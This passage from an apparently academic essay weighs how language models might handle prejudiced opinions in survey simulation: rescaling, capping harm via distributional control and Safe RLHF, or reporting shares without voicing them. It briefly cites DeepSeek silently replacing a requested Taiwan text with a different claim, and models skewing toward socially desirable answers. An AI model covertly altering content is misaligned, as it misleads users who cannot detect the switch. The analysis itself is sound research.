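Studies of censorship in chatbots give some reason to prefer this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes hard censorship, where a model openly refuses, from soft censorship, where it leaves things out without saying so. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) gives examples of hidden refusals. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, the Chinese model DeepSeek instead wrote one calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A user without the original text could easily have missed the switch. Neither study is about matching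 survey answers, but a rescaled distribution is also a soft omission, because each reply looks complete.

The measure used in the derivation rates declining as infinitely bad because nobody in the example declined, but this is more a limitation of the measure than a flaw in declining. The practical problems are more serious. A developer who added the removed 10% to SubPOP's "Refused" option would mix answers the developer removed with refusals by real people, so the removed share needs a separate label, such as "answer withheld". In conversation, if the model declines only when it has drawn answer E, a user who knows the rule can infer that answer. This hardly matters for a table of results, but a chatbot would be hinting at the hateful answer to one user in ten.

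### A population that does not exist

The main objection to rescaling is that its output can be mistaken for the views of a real population. The shares add up to 100%, so a reader can't tell from 33.3%, 27.8%, 22.2% and 16.7% that a tenth of the public is missing. A journalist could report that a third of the country welcomes these marriages and nobody wants them banned, and both statements would be false.

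The usual reply is to publish the rule and the excluded share. This helps because readers can then reverse the rescaling. If $h$ is 10%, they can multiply 33.3% by 0.9 to recover the true 30%. The only information they lose is how the excluded share was split, if it covered several answers. Survey researchers already do something similar. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* drops answers such as "don't know", calculates shares from the rest, and states that this removed between 0.3% and 13.7% of responses, depending on the question. *Spectrum Tuning* likewise rescales a model's probabilities over the valid answers before comparing them with people's, and separately reports the total probability of those answers before rescaling, which was only about half for models without further training.

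But disclosure works only if it is detailed. In Pew's 2017 poll, people with no more than a high school diploma were about three times as likely as people under 30 to say that an increase in interracial marriage was bad for society. No one could work out either group's opinions from a single average in a model's documentation. A chatbot user who sees a single answer is also unlikely to read the documentation.

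A developer can remove harmful answers from the training targets or from the model's outputs, and the choice affects whether the model can be used to estimate $h$. For a question that pollsters have asked, $h$ is in the survey. For a new question it has to be estimated, and a model trained on edited targets can't provide the estimate because it has learned to give the excluded answers almost no probability. If the system rejects harmful outputs instead, the fraction it rejects is an estimate of $h$. A developer who intends to disclose $h$ for new questions therefore has a good reason to train on the full distribution and filter the outputs, but this requires keeping a model that can still produce the hateful answers.

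## The case for limiting harmful answers without removing them

A chatbot that calls for a ban in one reply out of fifty probably does less harm than one that does so in one out of ten, and expressing unease is less harmful than calling for a ban. If harm depends on how often and how strongly a model expresses prejudice, a developer doesn't need to remove any answer completely. The developer can set a limit on harm, lower the probability of harmful answers until the model meets it, and otherwise keep the model's answers as close to the population's as possible.

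Suppose the developer caps answer E at 2%. The other answers then share 98% instead of 90%, so each rises by a factor of 1.089. Of every million people who ask, about 20,000 hear a call for a ban, compared with 100,000 under an exact match. The cost is

$$KL(Q\|P) = 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.10} + 0.98\ln 1.089 = 0.051 \text{ nats}$$

This divergence is about half of what results from removing E (0.105 nats). The divergence in the other direction, which is infinite after removal, is 0.084 nats. Anyone who looks at the model's answer shares can still see that some people want a ban.

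### Finding the closest distribution that meets a cap

Khalifa and colleagues developed the general method, called Generation with Distributional Control. The developer chooses some features of a text and sets a target average for each across everything the model writes. A constraint is pointwise if each text either meets it or breaks it, as when every text must be about sport. It is distributional if it applies only to the whole collection, as when half of all texts must mention a female character. Removing E is therefore a pointwise constraint, and capping it at 2% is a distributional one.

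Let $p$ be the original distribution, $c(y)$ the harm score of answer $y$, and $\kappa$ the highest average harm allowed. To find the distribution $q$ that meets the cap with the smallest $KL(q\|p)$, introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the cap and another, $\nu$, to make the shares sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} + 1 + \lambda c(y) + \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}}{Z}$$

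where $Z$ is the sum of $p(y)\,e^{-\lambda c(y)}$ over all answers. This is exponential reweighting. Answers with the same harm score keep their ratios to one another. If the population is already below the cap, $\lambda$ is zero and nothing changes. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, E disappears and the result is the rescaled distribution, so removal is the extreme case of a cap.

For a survey question, finding $\lambda$ means solving one equation. If E scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the 2% cap requires $\lambda = 1.69$, which multiplies E's odds by 0.18. For free text, nobody can list every possible output, so Khalifa and colleagues sampled many texts from the original model, weighted each one by its features, and adjusted the multipliers until the weighted averages were close to the targets. They stopped when the squared distance from the targets fell below 0.01, which allows an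 error of up to ten percentage points when there is only one feature. A search for a 2% cap starting from E's natural 10% would stop immediately, so small caps need a much stricter stopping rule.

Ordinary chatbot training has a similar target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training, rewards replies with high scores and penalizes the model for departing from its original version. Go and colleagues show that this amounts to aiming for a distribution proportional to $p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the score is the negative of the harm, $1/\beta$ corresponds to $\lambda$. In RLHF the developer sets this multiplier and accepts the resulting rate of harmful answers, whereas with a cap the developer sets the rate and solves for the multiplier.

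The choice between a cap and a fixed multiplier matters for the charity that hopes to cut support for a ban from 10% to 5%. A model capped at 2% would show 2% both before and after the campaign. A fixed multiplier of 1.69 would show 2% and then 1%, and anyone who knew the multiplier could recover the true figures, so it is better for research. But it would only reduce a view held by 60% of people to 22%, which makes it a weak safeguard against popular prejudice.

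### Scoring harm by degree

A cap on E alone does not account for how strongly the other answers express prejudice. Suppose the developer instead scores the harm of "uneasy" as 0.5 and "should be banned" as 1, and caps average harm at 0.05. The table compares the result with the cap on E alone and with removal.

| | Population | E capped at 2% | Average harm capped at 0.05 | E removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
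| A welcome | 30% | 32.7% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| B accept | 25% | 27.2% | 30.5% | 27.8% |
| C indifferent | 20% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| D uneasy | 15% | 16.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| E should be banned | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Average harm | 0.175 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| $KL(Q\|P)$ in nats | 0 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.105 |

Under the graded score, unease loses about as many points as support for a ban. Yet unease is lawful, and people can feel it without wanting to take away anyone's rights. Removing E would not meet this cap, because the 15% of people who feel uneasy contribute 0.075 to average harm before rescaling raises their share. The supposedly milder policy therefore penalizes ordinary discomfort more than removal does, and it changes the distribution almost as much.

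The outcome also depends heavily on the score assigned to "uneasy", which no survey supplies. If "uneasy" scores 0.25 instead of 0.5, its share falls only to 11.4%, and E's share is 2.2%. A developer can leave unease alone by scoring it as zero, but the method is then the same as the simple cap.

### Training a model to meet the target

The reweighted distribution assigns a weight to any given text, but it can't write one. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a model to approximate it, using a form of policy gradient. One model, $q$, writes a text $x$, and the training step raises the probability of that text in the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$:

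$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the text's weight under the target and $\alpha$ is the step size. Texts count for more if $q$ generates them too rarely. Whenever the trained model comes closer to the target than $q$, it replaces $q$ as the generator, which greatly speeds up training when the desired texts are rare.

Their main test used GPT-2, a model from 2019, after training on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women. With a target of 50%, training raised this to 36.7%. In a second test, they set four targets at once:

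| Subject of biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The reductions came much closer to their targets than the increases did, which is encouraging for a cap, but sports still ended up about a fifth above its target.

The shortfall for women shows that working out the right distribution doesn't guarantee a model that produces it. The loose stopping rule may explain part of the gap, since it would have accepted a target as low as 40%. Another experiment suggests that training is also a problem. Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and trained GPT-2 on most of them. The version that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of the texts it generated, and using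 it more often came with overfitting. A developer therefore has to measure how often the finished model gives harmful answers.

The developer can also impose the cap without training, by keeping the full model, accepting each E answer with a probability of 0.18, and drawing again whenever one is rejected. If the classifier that recognises E makes no mistakes, E then makes up 2% of the answers, and this takes only 9% more draws.

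### Better control since 2020

Later methods come closer to their targets. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, trained models to associate men and women with occupations either equally or in line with US labour statistics. When the targets were the labour statistics, two Llama chat models moved 50% to 62% closer to them, measured by KL divergence.

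In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose a marker for an attribute, such as "female", with a probability that matches a target, and then write a text that fits the marker. With a 50–50 gender target for British occupations, the average error of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 30.8 percentage points to 4.6. Because they sampled 100 texts per occupation, even a perfect model would have shown an error of about 4 points by chance. Errors were larger for real-world targets, at 7 to 16 points after training. A similar marker for each survey answer would let a developer cap E before the model starts writing its reply.

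Jiang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. On the 50–50 targets, all four models had the maximum error of 50 points, which means that each model always gave the same gender for a given occupation. Standard preference training therefore seems a poor way to make a model give an answer at a chosen rate.

Low target probabilities are especially hard to match. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, asked a small model to toss a biased coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. They then trained it by drawing a group of answers and rewarding each answer $x$ in proportion to $q(x) - \hat{p}(x)$, where $q$ is now the target share and $\hat{p}$ is the share among the other answers in the group. The probability of heads fell to 4.1%, which is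 still about eight times the target and twice a 2% cap.

The size of the reward matters because, if it depends only on whether an answer is too rare or too common, training with groups of 64 pushes an answer with a target of 0.1% up to about 1.1%. With the full reward, the method also worked well on opinion distributions from GlobalOpinionQA when the prompt stated the shares. The typical total variation distance, beyond what chance would produce, fell to 0.03 or 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the best adjustment of the model's randomness without training. The training lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about two points.

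Reinforcement learning can also disturb the harmless answers. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove that an ideal update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same number, which would preserve the ratios between A, B and C. In practice, each update is noisy, and they show that under certain conditions this noise gradually makes a model's answers less varied, even when every answer earns the same reward. A model could therefore stay within its cap on E while "welcome" gradually replaces "accept" and "indifferent".

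### An average cap and a cap on every question

The best-known method with an explicit cap on harm is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses one model to score helpfulness, $r$, and another to score harm, $c$. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the aim is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $d$ the cap. Training alternates between improving the model on $r - \lambda(c-d)$ and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while average harm is above the cap.

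This procedure doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the cap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points this out and instead requires the model to meet the cap with high confidence. The alternating updates can also be unstable, which matters because developers release the model from the last step. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model generates text.

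A model can meet a cap on average harm and still far exceed it on particular questions. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one reply has a harm score of −10 and another has a score of 5, so the average is below the limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. They trained models with a penalty that counts only positive scores, so that very safe replies can't offset unsafe ones. An automatic scorer rated 96% of the resulting Alpaca-7B model's replies as safe, compared with 91% under Safe RLHF. When GPT-4 judged the replies, the figures were 72% and 51%.

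Harm scores between 0 and 1 rule out this kind of credit for extra-safe replies, but a low rate of harmful answers on one question can still offset a high rate on another. If nine questions in ten attract no hateful answers, an average cap of 2% allows 20% on the tenth. The same problem arises with two questions, asked equally often, on which 10% and 60% of people give the excluded answer. The smallest change that brings the average down to 2% uses the same $\lambda$ for both. It leaves 0.3% on the first question, which is lower than necessary, and 3.7% on the second, where prejudice is more common.

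Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) avoid this in *Every Sample Counts* by giving each training example its own multiplier. In one experiment, they required a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse every unsafe prompt with at least a set probability. Among the worst 5% of test cases, the average violation was 0.09, compared with 0.31 when the requirement applied only on average. The model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on harmless requests fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint or the other methods lowered the win rate by 9%. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, tightening the average constraint left the largest violations in place.

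Strict limits on every question can be too restrictive if a few are unusually hard to meet. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tried letting the model exceed a limit with a penalty proportional to the square of the excess, which penalizes one large violation more than several small ones.

A cap per conversation is stricter still. If someone asks fifty questions and each answer has a 2% chance of being hateful, the chance of at least one hateful answer is 64%. Keeping that chance to 2% would mean capping the chance for each answer at about 0.04%. A limit that every individual answer must meet is the same as removal, because each answer is either hateful or not.

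The main objection to a cap is that someone from the minority group who receives the one reply in fifty that calls for a ban isn't helped by the other 49, which went to other people. A defender can answer that far fewer people receive such a reply than under an exact match, and that removal is also imperfect in practice. If a filter misses one E answer in five, E still makes up about 2% of the output.

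A developer who caps harmful answers at 2%, instead of aiming for zero and treating each one as a mistake to fix, accepts in advance that 20,000 people in a million will receive one. That is hard to justify for a public chatbot, which has no need to express prejudiced views. A cap makes more sense for a game or a simulated society with many characters, where users expect some prejudice and the designer wants to limit it.

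## The case for reporting prejudiced opinions but not voicing them

If a chatbot says "I would ban such marriages" to one user in ten, it insults some of those users without telling any of them how common the view is, because nobody can work out a percentage from a single reply. If it instead tells everyone who asks that 10% of adults would ban such marriages, they all learn this fact about the country without hearing the chatbot call for a ban. People who favour reporting therefore want the model to represent the full distribution, with nothing removed or capped, and want to restrict only what it says in the first person.

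Reporting opinions without voicing them also solves a problem that removing or capping prejudiced answers does not. Removing the hateful answers makes a chatbot less offensive, but if it picks its opinions at random, it is insincere even when it says "I welcome such marriages", because the user asked what it thought and got a random pick.

### Using an opinion and mentioning it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is crowded" uses the name to talk about a city, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name itself. A speaker can likewise use an opinion by asserting it or mention it by saying who holds it.

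| Voiced | Reported |
|---|---|
| I would ban such marriages. | In this survey, 10% of adults said they would ban such marriages. |
| I wouldn't want a gay neighbour. | In the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, 13% of Americans said they would not want homosexuals as neighbours. |
| Sex between unmarried adults is wrong. | About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. |

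Grammar alone doesn't settle whether a sentence reports an opinion or voices it. "One adult in ten recognises that such marriages should be banned" looks like a report, but "recognises" implies that those people are right. A slur can insult people even inside quotation marks, so a careful report paraphrases it. Conversely, a character in a novel can say "I would ban them" without anyone attributing the view to the novelist. The test is whether a reasonable listener would think the speaker endorses the opinion. This is hard to detect with automatic filters because quotation and endorsement can contain the same words.

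Reports can also include details that a voiced answer has to leave out. For the 1989 questions on whether the law should forbid or allow interracial marriage, a chatbot can give both results, with the date and wording, while a simulated respondent has to pick one answer to one version.

### Whether models know the percentages

Reporting only works if the model's figures are roughly right. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared three ways of getting an opinion distribution from a model: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, having the model write a sequence of 30 answers as if 30 people were replying, and asking it to state the percentages. They tested five models on political questions from OpinionQA, international questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they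 were to read various books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers for three of the models.

| | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Answer-letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

Giving every answer an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363. The stated percentages did better than this, and the answer-letter probabilities did much worse. Across the five models, the error was 9% to 44% larger for the sequences than for the stated percentages. Chance probably explains part of this difference, because 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would have been off by 0.115 on average. But chance can't explain the failure of the answer-letter probabilities. When Meister and colleagues told a model the exact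 bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip, its probabilities for heads and tails did not match that bias.

These models are now old, but later work has found the same gap. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 simulated respondents. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real distribution in total variation, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the percentages directly. The simulated respondents hardly varied. In a smaller test that repeated each question 50 times, 57% of the combinations of respondent and question produced the same answer every time. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were closer to the real distribution than the pooled answers were, at 0.34 against 0.49.

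Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In three model families, the assistant versions were worse than the base versions at sampling from a given distribution. For OLMo 2, the error grew at every stage of this training, from 0.24 for the base model to 0.44 for the finished assistant. Training another model further on ordinary text and code did not have this effect. Across nine behavioural-science tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were also more accurate when they stated a distribution than when they were sampled.

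Liu and colleagues' tests on the World Values Survey complicate this result. Stated percentages were no better than answer-letter probabilities at identifying a country's most popular answer, but they came closer to the spread of human answers. Average entropy (a measure of how evenly answers are spread) was 0.77 for humans, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for answer-letter probabilities. The stated percentages were still somewhat too even, which can produce good scores for the wrong reason. When one model gave percentages for a prompt that named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, apparently because Mongolians' answers were themselves spread almost evenly.

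Spreading percentages too evenly across the possible answers is a serious fault when a prejudice is rare, because a chatbot that did this would regularly tell people that the prejudice is more common than it is. Suppose a model's stated percentages for the marriage question were a third of the way from the true shares to equal shares. It would report a view held by 10% of people as 13%, and one held by 2% as 8%.

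Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions, so that the most likely stated answer agrees with the answer the model would actually give. Across six models, this raised agreement from 72% to 96%, but it also raised the average distance from human opinion from 0.29 to 0.34. That may be worthwhile for a simulator, but a chatbot that only reports opinions has no reason to accept the extra error, because nobody wants its own answers to match the public's. Because of the mismatch, however, a good result on whether the model reports the right share for answer E is little evidence of how often it gives E as its own opinion, so a developer has to test both.

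An average error of 0.22, or 22 points, is more than twice the share of answer E. If survey results already exist for a question, the chatbot should therefore look them up instead of relying on memory. For a new question, a developer could keep a separate model trained on survey shares, such as those in SubPOP, and have the chatbot present that model's probabilities as a rough estimate. The public would then not interact with the model that has learned to give hateful answers.

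### Social desirability bias and the third person

People often give survey answers that they expect others to approve of. Because of this social desirability bias, surveys may understate prejudice. Language models have a similar tendency, which Chapala, Mironov and Deng measured in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* to find out whether a change of wording could reduce it.

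They took ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on subjects such as racial diversity, gay marriage, refugees, gender roles and gun control. They then simulated 5,441 respondents, as many as in the human data, by drawing eight traits for each, including race, age, party and church attendance. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini answered every question as each respondent.

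For the nine questions with a recognisably more acceptable answer, Chapala and colleagues calculated a signed desirability gap:

$$D = \frac{S(Q) - S(P)}{Z}$$

$P$ is the human distribution and $Q$ is the model's. For questions whose options have no clear order, $S$ is the share of the desirable answer and $Z$ is 1. For questions with a scale, $S$ is the average position on the scale, with higher positions being more desirable, and $Z$ is the length of the scale. A positive $D$ means that the model gives more acceptable answers than people do. An ordinary divergence doesn't show the direction of the difference.

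| | Average $D$ with the original wording | Average size of the gap, ignoring its sign | Change in that size with third-person wording (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.224 | 0.314 | −0.064 (−0.122 to −0.006) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.117 | 0.178 | +0.029 (−0.089 to +0.148) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.187 | 0.198 | −0.043 (−0.082 to −0.004) |

All three models leaned towards the acceptable answer on average. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B is low partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The model overstated approval of racial diversity, for example, but chose "favor" on gay marriage less often than real respondents did.

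The third-person wording replaced direct questions to the model with questions about what "this respondent" would think. That is a small step from voicing towards reporting, and it helped two of the three models. It reduced GPT-4.1-mini's gap on racial diversity, which was +0.429, by about 0.13. The researchers suggest that the model may be less inclined to behave as if someone were judging it, may be less inclined to agree with the user, or may switch from playing a character to predicting one, but their experiment can't tell these explanations apart.

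The researchers' other attempts mostly failed. A fuller rewrite added more neutral language to the third-person wording on some questions. It reduced the average gap for the same two models, but the reduction was clear enough to expect on questions outside the nine only for Llama 3.1 8B. Reversing the sense of a question gave erratic results. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to value logic made its answers less like the public's, as did assuring it that nobody would judge its answers and asking it to be sincere. On ten World Values Survey questions tested in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, the fuller rewrite reduced bias in all three countries for only two questions.

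Nine questions are too few to generalize much from, and most of the average effects could be zero on a larger set. Because the desirable answers were also the more left-wing ones, $D$ partly measures political slant. Even where third-person wording narrowed the gap, it did so by only about a fifth. Asking a model about other people seems to bring out more of what it has learned about prejudice, but a developer can't assume the resulting figures are unbiased.

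### What developers' rules allow

Two leading developers have published rules that separate describing a view from endorsing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It distinguishes sincere assertions, which are first-person claims, from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes. A chatbot that picked its opinions at random from survey answers would break this rule with nearly every opinion it gave, including most of the tolerant ones, unless users knew what it was doing.

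Claude would not break the honesty rule by playing a bigot at a user's request, because the user has asked for a performance. Whether it should play the part depends on the potential harm, which Askell and colleagues leave mostly to judgement. They list seven things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and expressing prejudice isn't one of them. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it says unprompted than for what a user has requested, so a hateful opinion that Claude voiced at random in an ordinary conversation would be harder to defend than the same words in a play the user had asked for.

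They also tell Claude not to create false impressions through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis". This favours reporting and counts against presenting rescaled shares as public opinion. But a report is not always enough. The same document criticises replies that are deliberately vague to avoid controversy, and a user who asks whether such marriages should be legal might reasonably find a list of percentages evasive. Claude could give the figures and then say that it thinks adults should be free to marry. A rule for how a chatbot should describe other people's views doesn't settle whether it should have its own.

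OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The February 2025 version, as quoted in Libertarian Guide's *AI Should Empower People to Explore, Debate, and Create Without Arbitrary Restrictions*, forbids content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", but permits critical or factual discussion of those agendas, for instance in news reporting or education. This closely matches the distinction between voicing and reporting, but it applies to violent extremism. A peaceful call for a marriage ban would more naturally come under a separate rule against hateful content directed at protected groups.

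Under the same version, models should take an objective point of view, which according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* includes "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". It's unclear whether a view held by 10% of the public counts as significant, or whether an opinion poll is a reliable source for it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, users can change the default of objectivity but not the ban on hateful content. ChatGPT could therefore write a one-sided essay on immigration at a user's request, but not one that demeans immigrants as a group.

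### Simulations that need speakers

A model that only reports how common a prejudice is can simulate a survey, but not interviews, conversations or artificial societies, where it has to play individual people. In a simulated test of an anti-discrimination law, for example, some of the landlords have to turn down tenants out of prejudice.

One answer is to separate choosing the characters' opinions from acting them out. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) compared the usual approach, in which each character decides independently, with asking the model once for the whole distribution. The characters were based on 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Turkey. In 20 runs across four scenarios, the most popular option received 36% of the stated distribution on average, but 69% of the characters' independent choices. The effect was strongest where one option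 seemed obviously correct, and most assistants probably treat questions about discrimination as having such an option.

Özkan therefore recommends getting the distribution first and then assigning answers to the characters. The chance that character $i$ receives answer $y$ depends on both the stated share $\hat{P}(y)$ and how well the answer suits that character, $s_i(y)$:

$$\Pr(y \mid i) \propto s_i(y)\,\hat{P}(y)$$

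In a town of 1,000 people, about 100 would receive answer E, but this formula doesn't guarantee that total, so a careful designer would check it. The model then plays each character with the opinion already fixed. The designer requests the distribution only once, however many characters there are, and the simulation no longer depends on the model's poor sampling.

In three model families, the stated distributions had 26% to 37% more spread than the human ones, while the usual approach produced about half the human spread. The stated distributions may also reflect memory more than understanding. For a past national election, the stated vote shares differed from the official result by only 0.05 in total variation, but that result was widely known before the models' training ended. When the model predicted each person's vote from their values, the largest party got 88% instead of its true 43%.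 Özkan also found only weak evidence that the model captured how opinions differ between groups, so the 100 people with answer E could easily be the wrong ones.

Jang and colleagues suggest a simpler method for when every character needs its own answer. They shuffle the options and rephrase the question at random for each character. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost, but that is still far worse than the 0.22 error when the model states percentages.

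With either method, the model still has to write the bigot's lines. The objection therefore works against a strict ban on voicing, but not against one that applies only where a user could take the words as the chatbot's own view. Researchers running a closed simulation know that the model is playing a part. The narrower ban is harder to apply to a companion app or a social-media account, where people may not know that someone assigned the character's words.

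### Whether reporting a prejudice encourages it

A model that matches the distribution of opinions exactly would show a call for a ban to one user in ten, but if it reports the distribution instead, every user who asks learns that one adult in ten wants a ban. Learning this may encourage some of those who privately agree.

The best-known evidence comes from *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), by Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin. Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they recruited people in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win and offered to donate a dollar to an anti-immigration organisation on each participant's behalf. Of the participants who believed their choice was anonymous, 54% agreed to the donation, compared with 34% of those who knew that a researcher might contact them about their answers. This gap disappeared among participants who had first read a forecast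 that Trump was certain to win their state. The forecast made people more willing to show the support they already had, without increasing private support for the organisation.

This is a reason for concern, but the information in that experiment suggested that a view was popular. Users who read that 10% of people want a ban also learn that 90% don't. The effect probably depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who had guessed 30% learns that the view is less common than they thought, while someone who had guessed 2% learns that it is more common.

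Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can reduce discrimination. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. All the men could then choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group.

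Neither experiment involved a chatbot, and neither tested a report that a small minority holds a hateful view. Together they suggest that accurate figures do the most good where people overestimate prejudice and the most harm where they underestimate it. This makes it more worrying that models state percentages that are too evenly spread across answers, since a chatbot that says 8% of people hold a view when only 2% do could make that view seem more acceptable than it is.

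How the chatbot presents the figure probably matters too. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) found that people were more willing to express stigmatised opinions, including anti-immigrant ones, when they could point to a respectable-looking reason. A chatbot that adds the supporters' best arguments to every percentage might supply such reasons. It would be safer to give the share who disagree alongside the share who agree, and to explain the arguments only when someone asks.

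That won't help much where most people share the prejudice. A chatbot that tells South Koreans that 80% of their compatriots would not want a gay neighbour is accurate, but it may well make hostility easier to express. Giving a false figure or denying having one would be dishonest, but the chatbot has no duty to bring up the subject with people who haven't asked.

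## What removal does to the opinions that remain

Rescaling preserves the ratios between the permitted answers to one question in one population. It doesn't preserve the differences between groups or the links between questions, and the rescaled shares poorly predict how people would answer if the harmful option weren't offered. All of this would be true even if the filter removed every call for a ban and nothing else.

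### Groups look more alike

Suppose pollsters ask two groups about marriages into the minority, with three possible answers.

| | Group X | Group Y | Gap in points | X rescaled | Y rescaled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 60% | 85% | 25 | 85.7% | 89.5% | 3.8 |
| Uneasy | 10% | 10% | 0 | 14.3% | 10.5% | 3.8 |
| Should be banned | 30% | 5% | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The gap in acceptance almost disappears because rescaling multiplies X's remaining shares by 1.43 and Y's by only 1.05. The more people in a group want a ban, the more rescaling increases the shares of its other answers. Someone from the minority who used such a model to compare two towns would conclude that they were about equally welcoming, although three in ten residents of one want a ban. The model would also show a difference in unease that is not in the survey.

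Removal can even reverse the order of the groups. If X's answers were 60% accept, 5% uneasy and 35% ban, removing the "ban" answers and rescaling the rest would raise its acceptance to 92.3%, higher than Y's. A divided group can therefore look more tolerant than one in which nearly everyone is tolerant.

Disclosure can fully correct this, but only if the developer publishes the excluded share for each group. A reader who knows that X's excluded share is 30% can multiply 85.7% by 0.7 to recover the original 60%. A single excluded share for the whole population isn't enough to recover the original figures. If the groups are the same size, the overall excluded share is 17.5%, and multiplying both rescaled figures by 0.825 gives 70.7% and 73.8%, which are still only 3.1 points apart. For a dataset like SubPOP, full disclosure could require publishing up to 70,000 excluded shares, one for every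 combination of group and question.

### Opinions on other subjects shift

Some filters remove all of a person's answers instead of only the offending ones. A developer who trains a model on interview transcripts might discard every transcript that contains a hateful passage, and a designer of a simulated survey might reject any respondent who gives an excluded answer.

Say 20% of a population hold the excluded view, and 70% of them favour tariffs on imports, compared with 40% of everyone else. Support for tariffs in the whole population is $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 46\%$. Once the filter has dropped the people with the excluded view, it is 40%. In general, if $t_E$ is support among the people dropped and $t_R$ is support among the rest, the change is

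$$-h\,(t_E - t_R) = -0.2 \times 0.3 = -0.06$$

The model now understates support for tariffs by six points, even though nobody decided that supporting them was harmful. The same happens to any opinion or trait that is more common among the people removed. Dropping everyone who told Pew in 2017 that more interracial marriage was bad for society would remove 14% of people aged 65 and older but 5% of those under 30, so the remaining sample would be younger as well as more tolerant.

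The losses can also add up across a questionnaire. Suppose 5% of respondents give a hateful answer to each of ten questions. A filter that drops every respondent with at least one hateful answer removes 5% of them if the same people give all the hateful answers, but about 40% if the answers are independent.
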